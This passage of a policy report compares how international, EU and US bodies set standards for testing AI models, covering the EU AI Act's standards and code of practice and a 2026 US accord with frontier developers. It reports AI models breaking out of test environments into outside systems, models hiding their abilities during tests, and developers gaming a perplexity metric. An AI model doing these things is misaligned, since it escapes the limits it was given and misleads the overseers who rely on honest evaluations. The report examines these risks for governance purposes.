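Ten countries and the EU, nearly all of them rich and friendly with the United States, signed the Seoul Declaration at the 2024 summit. Fort wanted their institutes to agree on standards among themselves and perhaps submit them to SC 42 later. The Network comes closest to this model, although its membership differs from the list of signatories because Kenya has joined and Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. Its record supports the high mark for responsiveness. But it has agreed on methods but not safety thresholds, and there is no sign that it has submitted anything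 to SC 42. Fort foresaw that most institutes would need a wider mandate to set standards.

The Network has not moved towards the second model. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American institute takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Fort had named American suspicion of China's role in international standards as the main barrier.

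In the third model, institutes advise their countries' delegations to SC 42 and supply experts. Governments use this route, but Singapore's regulator and NIST's standards staff have been more visible in it than the institutes. The low mark for expertise now looks too harsh, since people who build AI tests for MLCommons and SaferAI also work on SC 42's documents. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, is also an odd choice. Fort notes that NIST listed it among the subjects that need more research, and a method that is still changing does not suit SC 42, the slowest of the three forums.

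Fort argued that the models could run side by side, with the institutes keeping them consistent. The first and third are both running, but mostly separately.

### China and the question of membership

China takes an active part in ISO, IEC and the ITU. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) cites a count by China's market regulator of 29 general standards, such as those on data governance and security, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. This is the Chinese government's own count, and leading a standard's development may mean anything from proposing it to finishing it. SC 42 had only 66 standards published or under way when Fort counted them in August 2024, so many of the 78 probably belong to other committees. Even so, China clearly has the staff and the interest to influence an international text on AI testing. Its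 regulator also says it has worked with several other countries on a proposed guideline for the risks of generative AI.

China has also begun to build an institution. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. This intergovernmental body will have its headquarters in Shanghai and will aim to promote cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI. China presents it as a response to the wishes of the Global South. Its reported aims do not include writing standards or testing models. If the organization took up either, it would satisfy ISO's rules on legal status and broad membership more easily than the Network could.

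There is a good case for keeping the Network small. The three institutes in the pilot found why their scores differed by meeting every week and sharing their code and logs. A group of 45 countries could hardly work like that. Some of the material is also dangerous, since a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains hints on how to do it. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought even the existing ten members were too many to share unreleased models, because companies would object and some members had weaker security than others.

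One argument against relying on a small group is that it can miss the laws and customs of places it doesn't include. The network has no members from China or Latin America and only one from Africa. In the second exercise, Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry did not work as a test, because his copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. Assessors in Hong Kong would have applied different law and might have reached different verdicts on other prompts too.

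A method without China's agreement also does little about models that Chinese companies develop, although someone could use one of them in a cyberattack on any country. Developers could face two sets of tests, and a country outside both camps would have to choose between them. A standard from SC 42 would carry more weight under trade law, and China would have one vote on it, which is not enough to block the text alone. But a method that the American government promotes as a way to counter authoritarian influence would be harder to get approved there.

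The two cases mostly concern different material. Advice on separating the questions used for tuning from those used in the final test, keeping logs, checking automated judges and reporting uncertainty reveals nothing dangerous, and the Network has already published it. Its members could propose this advice to SC 42, where China and other countries could amend it and vote. The questions in a test for cyberattacks or biological weapons could stay with a few institutes that trust each other. Canada's paper on openness makes a similar distinction.

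Chinese experts could also take part in some of the testing. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested admitting China as a non-voting associate member, or individual bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab as observers on particular projects. Repeating the 2024 pilot would be a low-risk way to begin, because the pilot used a public model and public benchmarks. If a Chinese team got a different score, both sides would have a practical reason to compare their code.

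## The European Union: formal standards and a code of practice

The International Network's advice is voluntary, but one of its members, the European Union, has a law that obliges developers to test their AI. The AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2025, relies on two kinds of document to explain how to comply. The European Commission asked standards bodies to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It also had independent experts draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with companies and civil society groups. The experts finished the code in a little over nine months, while the standards bodies took more than three years to produce the first standard that the Commission accepted.

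### How a harmonised standard takes legal effect

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", for example, and accuracy must be "appropriate". The EU has written product law this way since 1985, leaving the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard acquires legal effect in five steps:

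1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard and lists the legal requirements it should cover.
2. **Drafting.** A committee of experts writes the text. For the AI Act this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up together in June 2021. Seven Commission officials follow its work and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
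3. **Enquiry and vote.** Anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body. The national bodies then vote.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and its own request.
5. **Citation.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, with an annex that matches each clause to a legal requirement.

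After the fifth step, anyone who follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and has followed a cited standard on data quality. A regulator who thinks the training data was poor would have to show that the software breaks the law. A competitor that used its own method would have to show that the method meets the law's requirements.

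The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) applies the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The company in the example could not rely on its data standard if the regulator questioned its system's accuracy. Governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after it has been cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

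The Commission's assessment criteria make it hard to divide the work as Roberts and Ziosi suggest. The criteria call for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that others can reproduce. ISO's overview of AI testing would probably not meet them, because it lets each developer decide what counts as acceptable performance. A harmonised standard therefore has to contain much of the detail that Roberts and Ziosi would leave to consortia and institutes, or refer to a specific outside document that contains it.

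### Common specifications, the fallback

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that does not comply with the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. It can do this only if the Official Journal lists no suitable standard and none is expected soon. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they are harder to ignore, because a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

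The conditions looked easy to meet by early 2026, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use its power to adopt common specifications. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish and to fill any gaps with guidance, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, points to an unresolved copyright problem that could affect both access to common specifications and their compatibility with international standards. The Commission would also need people to write the specifications, and most of the experts who know the subject best are already in JTC 21.

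### Forty-one months to the first citation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards in ten areas by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and sets a later deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
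| June 2026 | The Council gives final approval to later dates for the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first of the requested standards |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites it |

Official accounts give different dates for the second deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while a working paper from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible, since two months would not have been enough for a public enquiry and a vote. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for nearly all the standards.

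Part of the delay came from starting before the law was final. The first request was based on a proposal for the law, as the European Commission noted when it replaced the request, so the experts spent their first year working from a text that politicians were still changing. The Commission's review in February 2025 also found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. JTC 21 also depended on supporting ISO and IEC standards, and its timetable included assumptions about when they would be ready, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

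CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes JTC 21 as having the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had seen broad participation slow down SC 42, but the update does not give this as a reason for the delay.

The emergency measures narrowed the committee's agenda and the group drafting the standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the governing boards postponed all new projects outside the Commission's request. Two weeks later they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

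Several JTC 21 members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. National bodies can still vote down a draft at the enquiry stage. But under the measures, if the draft passes, comments from the enquiry are held for the next edition. A country that supports a draft but finds one serious error in it must either vote against the whole text or accept the error for now. The December timetable did set aside short, fixed periods for dealing with comments, so the experts may have corrected some mistakes before publication.

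The first standard to result was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The table compares the request with the list of drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

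| Subject | Main document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Logging (automatic record-keeping) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft issued for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Information for users | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
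| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Luxembourg's list of major drafts has no separate title for robustness, the tenth subject. The date for logging comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). ETSI's AI security standard did not come from this request and gives no presumption of conformity under the Act.

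A company can now follow an official standard for its internal procedures, but not for showing that its system is accurate or its data representative. The EU began with internal procedures, which change the slowest and have the least to do with testing.

The missing standards were one reason for the "digital omnibus", the package of amendments that EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June. It changed the dates as follows:

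| Rules | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Obligations for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those obligations | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The extra 16 months for the listed uses may not be enough. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the logging standard around May 2027, but any draft that entered its enquiry after December 2026 would be cited only after the rules begin to apply. Companies also need time to put a standard into practice.

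### The international standards Europe accepted and rejected

European standards bodies prefer to build on international texts, and agreements with ISO and IEC let them adopt those texts in full. AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* lists two that they adopted: the technical report that treats bias as a form of inaccuracy, and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing machine-learning systems. Both help experts use the same terms, but they could not support a presumption of conformity because they don't set out what a company's product must achieve.

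The Commission rejected the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting the Act's quality management requirement. It found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and in the purpose of the two systems. ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty that affects an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

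A bank's software might wrongly refuse loans to members of a minority. For the bank, the risk might be lost business or a lawsuit, and both could be small. The refused customers face a much larger risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their systems affect people, but it lets them set their own objectives and decide which risks to accept. A regulator could therefore hardly presume that the bank had obeyed the law because it met the standard.

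The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which helped review the drafts, says technical standards define concrete ways to meet the Act's requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, also does not do this, because it offers only guidance, with no requirements an inspector could check.

These decisions weaken one of the main arguments for giving ISO the general layer. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to meet a separate European standard on nearly the same subject. But the problem is mostly the content of ISO's standard. If ISO had written it around harm to individuals, Europe might have adopted it and saved JTC 21 some work.

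### A code written in nine months

The code of practice covers a different part of the Act, the rules for general-purpose models. Providers of these models have to document them and respect copyright. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is true of the leading companies' main models.

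The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, chaired the working groups and wrote the code. About a thousand companies, civil society groups and researchers could comment on three public drafts. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. On 1 August the Commission confirmed that the code was adequate, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports.

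Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code that summer. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Signing the code of practice has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. According to PYMNTS, a news site on digital business, the Commission's guidelines state that signing gives no presumption of conformity, although the AI Office may take it into account when monitoring a company. Meta, which did not sign, is still bound by the obligations and has to find its own way of showing that it meets them.

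The comparison with JTC 21 makes the code look somewhat better than it should. The experts did not need the approval of national bodies, a company that disliked the result could decline to sign, and the text did not have to be precise enough for an inspector to check every clause. Still, the code covers subjects that change faster than data quality or record-keeping, and it was ready before the obligations applied.

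### What the code requires of tests

The safety and security chapter has ten commitments. A signatory must write a framework for managing systemic risk, identify and analyse the risks of each model, decide whether they are acceptable, and protect the model from misuse and theft. It must always assess four risks: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must report its findings to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market.

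Article 55 of the Act calls for evaluations that follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No European standard contains such protocols, so the code gives general conditions instead:

- **Method.** Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous. The result should reflect what the model did and not a fault in the test, it should hold outside the laboratory, and others should be able to reproduce it. Companies can choose among benchmarks, red teaming, studies of how much a model helps people, and other methods.
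- **Effort.** Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, with the tools and skills that a realistic attacker would have. They must also guard against a model that hides its abilities during a test.
- **People.** The testers need relevant expertise, enough time and computing power, and adequate access to the model.
- **Independence.** Outside evaluators must test the model as well. A company can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

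For example, under the code, a company about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software would have to give the model suitable software tools and a reasonable number of attempts during testing, and have an outside team do its own tests. Running an old hacking benchmark with a short prompt and reporting a low score would not be enough. The code would not specify which exercises either team should use.

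This is close to the division that Roberts and Ziosi proposed, although two companies can meet the code with tests of different difficulty. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network could reduce this difference, but the code does not require companies to follow it.

Companies also decide how much risk to accept. They define levels of risk in advance, usually by what a model can do, and explain which levels they consider acceptable and why. The AI Office can challenge and reject that judgement, whereas no public authority can reject the thresholds used for AILuminate's grades.

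### The AI Office as author, examiner and enforcer

Most AI Safety Institutes depend on companies' goodwill to see new models. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to start proceedings that may end in a fine of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies so far and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

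The same office organised the writing of the code and sends most of the Commission's observers to JTC 21. It will also help judge the finished standards. Combining these roles helps keep the documents consistent and gives the office early warning of poor drafts. It also means that an official who has advised a committee for three years may later work in the unit that assesses the committee's standards.

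The European Commission has begun to explain the code in more detail. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a Commission report published in October, interprets one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that these arrangements work. In a large developer, these might fall to a board committee, the head of research, a chief risk officer and the internal auditors. A standards committee could have written much the same report, which uses legal interpretation, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist.

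The European Commission relies on the existing text for AI agents. In an answer on its help desk for the Act, it lists the parts of the code that already deal with autonomy and tool use, and describes its views on agents as preliminary.

### Whether the code will become a standard

Under the Act, providers may rely on the code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Following that standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which the code cannot. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such a standard, according to European Parliament Research. Nobody can write a harmonised standard without a request, and JTC 21 has paused other projects, which leaves little room to prepare one voluntarily in the meantime.

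There are sensible reasons to delay a formal standard on testing advanced models. JTC 21 is late with nine of its ten subjects, and the standard would have to meet the Commission's demand for reproducible tests in a field where tests stay useful for only a few months. But delay would hurt companies that want legal certainty, and regulators outside Europe, who may find it easier to accept a formal standard than a code that one jurisdiction's officials arranged.

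In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new standardisation law that would add a third way. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law would allow greater use of outside technical specifications "under defined conditions and safeguards". Other standards organisations could contribute to urgent or highly specialised work, and interim documents could support conformity while a full standard was being developed. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

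This would bring the partnership model into European law. A harmonised standard on testing could set the general rules and refer to a benchmark from MLCommons or a method from an institute, if their owners met the conditions. Parliament and the Council still have to agree. Even four years is longer than EN 18286 took, so the outside specifications would probably help AI standards more than the faster procedure would.

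### Private bodies and fundamental rights

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their AI standards will help determine what protection people get when software decides who gets a job or a loan. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was letting them write law in private. The group cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in making certain standards available. The group wanted the drafting to be open too, asking for disclosure of the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings.

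The Commission replied that the drafts have no legal effect before citation, so the judgments do not apply to them. In any case, it could not have named the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. To answer the charge that large technology companies dominate, it cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

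That survey does not settle much, because "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainants wanted to know whether it does. The survey also counts people without considering how much more time company experts can spend on standards. However, Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the EU pays for groups like it to take part. The EU's average yearly grants to these groups, for standards work on all subjects, range from 366,000 euros for the trade unions to 1.65 million for small businesses.

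The Commission's main defence is that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work, and many of them work for companies that sell AI. Conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own advisers would exclude them. A parliament could not have written a method for measuring the accuracy of speech recognition, let alone kept it up to date.

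This is persuasive for methods of measurement and less so for limits, because engineers have no special authority to decide how large a gap between men's and women's results is tolerable. In its checklist, the Commission tells drafters to avoid interpreting the law, but they have to interpret it to set a pass mark for bias, and a standard without a pass mark may be too vague to cite. The legislators, or the Commission in a common specification, could set the limit and leave the measurement to JTC 21.

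In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The code's drafters published three versions for anyone to read, while outsiders cannot see JTC 21's working documents until the public enquiry.

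## Frontier developers: safety standards agreed between companies and the US government

The EU can fine a large AI developer that fails to assess its models' risks, but no federal law gives the US government a similar power. During 2026 the White House and the largest American developers negotiated voluntary commitments instead, and some developers began planning their own standards body. ISO and IEC had no visible role in the negotiations or the planning.

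### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit whose technical reports are based on workshops and discussions among the member companies' safety staff. Countries do not vote on these reports, and members do not have to follow them.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 Forum report, covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The methods it describes include benchmarks, red teaming and controlled trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. One developer could give 20 biology students a day to plan an experiment while another gives 200 untrained people a month. Both could be following the report, but their results would not be comparable. A specification would have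 to set the participants, the task, the time allowed, whether the model's safeguards are on, and how large a difference between the groups counts as dangerous. The report is therefore closer to a general standard than to a specification, although the Forum has the knowledge to write one.

The Forum has no liaison with SC 42, though its members' employees could take the same ideas there as national experts.

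### From an executive order to an accord

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on advanced AI | Agencies must set up a classified cyber test and a voluntary framework; developers can stay out |
| 2 July | Press report of talks on release standards | Nothing |
| 14 July | Google DeepMind's chief executive proposes a standards body | Nothing |
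| 15 September | OpenAI says it is working on such a body with Anthropic and Google | Nothing |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promise controls, audits and regular meetings on standards |
| 4 October | President Trump names the head of a federal task force | Officials coordinate policy; companies get no new duties |

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, who get it early to help protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory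 licensing.

This is the most specific test in the American arrangement, with a benchmark and a threshold, but both are secret. Secrecy makes sense for a test of hacking ability, but it means that a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and that no foreign regulator or standards body can cite the test. NIST, which normally deals with standards bodies, has only a consultative role.

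Technology companies influenced the order before Trump signed it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for a nearly identical draft in late May, then cancelled it after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Stan (2026) notes in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that an earlier version had a much longer review period. Citing the Financial Times, Stan reported that the July talks covered benchmarks, release timelines, and who could use new models in the United States and abroad.

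Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The administration was soon considering a similar independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

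By September, several researchers had issued public warnings as they left AI companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. A day earlier, Trump had dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes", but two weeks later he signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI.

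Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

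The following Sunday, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, predicts that Clayton will implicitly allow the six companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation, which would write safety specifications and rules for responding to incidents. Clayton knows this model well because he oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC.

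### What the accord's auditors would check

The accord has four layers. A company must have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment and stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team must check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator must then assess them independently. A committee of independent board members must receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

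These requirements apply to an organisation, and standards bodies write this kind of general text well. ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic and other companies use, already requires internal audits and management reviews. The developers and the White House have therefore written their own one-page general layer before anyone has written the specifications that should go beneath it.

The gap matters most for the outside auditor, who has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company uses software to detect attempts by its models to enter outside systems, and expects the software to catch 60 per cent of them. If it does, it is operating as intended. A specification could instead require the software to catch at least 475 of 500 staged attempts, with a limit on false alarms. (These figures are all invented.) An auditor could then fail a company that met its own target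 but not the specification.

Anthropic has already reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Mascellino notes that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they may still write the missing specifications.

### The argument over perplexity

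On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

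Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

If a model gives the four words of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the values of −log₂ p are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. Their average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model would have a lower perplexity.

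One advantage of the measure is that anyone using the same probabilities gets the same result, as with the ITU's formula for peak data rates. Another is that it has no maximum score, whereas models reached the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 within six months.

This formula can still give different results for models that predict a passage equally well. Suppose a second model treats "The cat" as one token and "sat down" as another, and gives each a probability of 1/16. Both models then give the whole passage a probability of 1/256, but the second model's perplexity is 16 because the same 8 bits are spread over two tokens instead of four. Dividing the bits by the passage's 16 characters gives both models the same result, 0.5 bits per character.

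Developers could also easily game the score. Under OpenAI's proposal, a lower perplexity would bring a company to the next limit sooner, so a developer might want its model to look worse than it is. It could halve the probability of every likely word and spread the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary. This would double the first model's perplexity from 4 to 8. The most likely word would usually stay the same, and software could reverse the change whenever the model was used outside the test. A company that wanted to impress investors could instead lower its model's perplexity by training on the test passage.

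A neutral specification would have to settle at least these points:

| Decision | Problem it addresses | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Models divide text into different tokens | Bits per byte of text |
| Text | A model may have seen it, or it may suit one company | New, secret passages in several languages and subjects |
| Model version | Training a model as an assistant changes its predictions | Test the base model, before that training |
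| Context | Prediction improves when the model can read more of what came before | The same amount of preceding text for every model |
| Tester | A developer can alter the probabilities | An outsider runs the original model |

OpenAI's choice of text illustrates the second row. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), it reported how well its models predicted its own code. This test is useful for tracking one company's progress, but competitors could not repeat it unless OpenAI gave them the code, and a score on code is weak evidence of a model's ability in biology.

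ISO could standardise the formula and unit for perplexity, which would not go out of date. An AI Safety Institute would be better suited to keeping the test text secret, since it has no model to sell. Neither could answer Kaplan's main objection, because even a perfectly reliable measure of prediction would not measure everything a model can do. For example, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, and its perplexity on a given text would not have shown the difference.

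Kaplan also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss that improvement, so the specification would also need to test models on dangerous tasks. At the start of December, the companies that had promised to meet about standards were still disagreeing in public about what to measure.

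### What the developers bring

The obvious advantage is speed. The accord came less than four months after the June order, about a tenth of the time ISO allows a committee to reach its final vote. This comparison overstates the advantage because the accord is only a page long and contains no test, but the developers could probably also agree on a test much faster than SC 42 could.

The companies also have information that nobody else does. They found out about their models' break-ins before the public, and they can see unreleased models, internal logs and failed safeguards. A committee that waits for published research will usually be writing about last year's systems. But companies may not act on what they know. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began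 hacking outside systems.

Direct adoption may be the greatest benefit. Few companies adopt international AI standards, but the leaders of six major AI companies signed this accord themselves. Meta was among the six, though it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. It probably signed as much because the accord requires little as because companies were involved early.

### Six companies and everyone else

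Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. A test that costs a million dollars per model would burden a start-up far more than Google, so an industry body could harm small competitors even if its members sincerely believed in the test. Senator Bernie Sanders told an event in Washington that the world needs "binding international safety rules", not voluntary industry standards, as eNCA reports.

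The cartel charge could apply in a legal sense, because American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers could probably defend a common method of measuring cyber capabilities, because customers benefit from comparable results. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, and OpenAI's proposed limits come close to such an agreement.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt an abuse of standard-setting from competition law, even though many governments routinely adopted the code involved. Makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited new members to a standards association and packed its annual meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards bodies can face if their procedures are open, balanced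 and based on consensus, but it does not protect the companies that take part. A closed body of six developers would be unlikely to qualify for this limit.

FINRA has better defences because it has thousands of members, its board has more public representatives than industry ones, and the SEC has to approve its rules. An AI body that copied only the industry funding would lack most of what makes FINRA tolerable. The FTC chairman's place on the task force could help developers learn what competition law allows, but the FTC could also find it awkward to challenge an arrangement that the task force had encouraged.

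Foreign governments have no role in the accord. Nguyen and his co-authors at the Council on Foreign Relations, one of whom was NIST's chief AI adviser, expect allies to be reluctant to accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards. Nguyen later suggested giving allies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, a forum in which to comment. A right to comment would still fall well short of the openness that the WTO's principles call for in setting international standards.

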